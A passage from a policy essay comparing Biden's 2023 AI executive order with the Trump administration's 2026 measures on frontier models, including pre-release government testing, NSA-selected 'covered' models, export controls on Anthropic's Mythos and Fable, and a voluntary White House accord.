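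Older provisions were more likely to rest on a statute, which protects a provision whatever its age. Trump removed older work that rested only on Biden's orders about race or policing, for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Newer work survived where it served national security or a policy of moving quickly on AI. A provision's survival is therefore better evidence of its legal basis and political support than of when it began.

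### Federal oversight of frontier models in 2026

For sixteen months the Trump administration mostly left AI developers alone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, treats that announcement as the trigger for what followed.

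National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", and officials drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Trump withdrew the draft hours before a signing ceremony in May, out of concern that it would slow American companies in the race with China, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

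That order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

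Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, but in practice the entire public lost access until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report, apparently from Amazon, of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It found no formal testing or agreed threshold behind the decision. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

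Conner thinks these steps amount to a licensing system and notes that the duties Biden placed on AI and cloud companies were small by comparison. The comparison is fair, since Section 4.2 did not let Biden delay a model's release. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, PYMNTS reported in *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) that some in the industry were "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation".

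On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The pact calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

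### Would such oversight have come anyway?

The Trump administration, which had campaigned against Biden's order, later asked for early access to frontier models. This suggests that the pressure to seek such access did not depend on Biden's choices or on the concern about AI risk in 2023. Conner, a critic of Trump, accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos in a similar way. The two administrations' methods also differed enough that Trump's was probably not simply copying Biden's.

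| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's measures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | Public alarm and forecasts about later models | The demonstrated abilities of one model |
| How officials select models | Published compute threshold | Classified tests of hacking ability |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | National Security Agency |
| Duty on developers | Report training, security and test results | None in the June order |
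| Power over release | None | None in the June order; export controls in practice |

Just Security argues that the real advance is a government test that could show when a model has become dangerous, and rejects the common view that the June order quietly borrowed from Biden. Such a test is easier to build for hacking than for biological weapons, because a model either exploits a software flaw or fails to. In 2023 officials had no comparable test and used computing power as a substitute.

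Still, the government had earlier work to build on in 2026. A month before the June order, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* traces the arrangement to August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI had since renegotiated to suit Trump's priorities. The September accord also had a precedent in the voluntary safety commitments that five of its six signatories, all except xAI, made to Biden in 2023.

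The preparation seems to have helped little on 12 June, when officials acted without a threshold or a settled legal route. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that export law has to be stretched to fit the case. It adds that officials probably could not have used the Biden-era control on model weights, because the Trump administration had abandoned it in May 2025. Conner's 2023 proposal had asked the National Security Council to set out what a president could lawfully do about a dangerous domestic AI system, but Biden's order did not include that task.

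The order's reporting requirement might have helped if it had lasted. Anthropic would almost certainly have had to tell the Commerce Department about Mythos's training and any tests of its ability to exploit software flaws. Officials may have learned some of this anyway through the voluntary agreement, so the effect of losing the requirement is hard to measure.

Without the 2023 surge, federal oversight of frontier models would probably still have arrived, perhaps two or three years later and after a frightening demonstration. The security agencies would likely have led it and looked first at hacking. They would have had less experience testing unreleased models and fewer working arrangements with the companies that made them. But 2026 is an imperfect guide to a world without the surge, because the alarm of 2023 had also shaped the companies' safety policies and their habit of publishing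 findings about dangerous capabilities, which produced Anthropic's announcement about Mythos.
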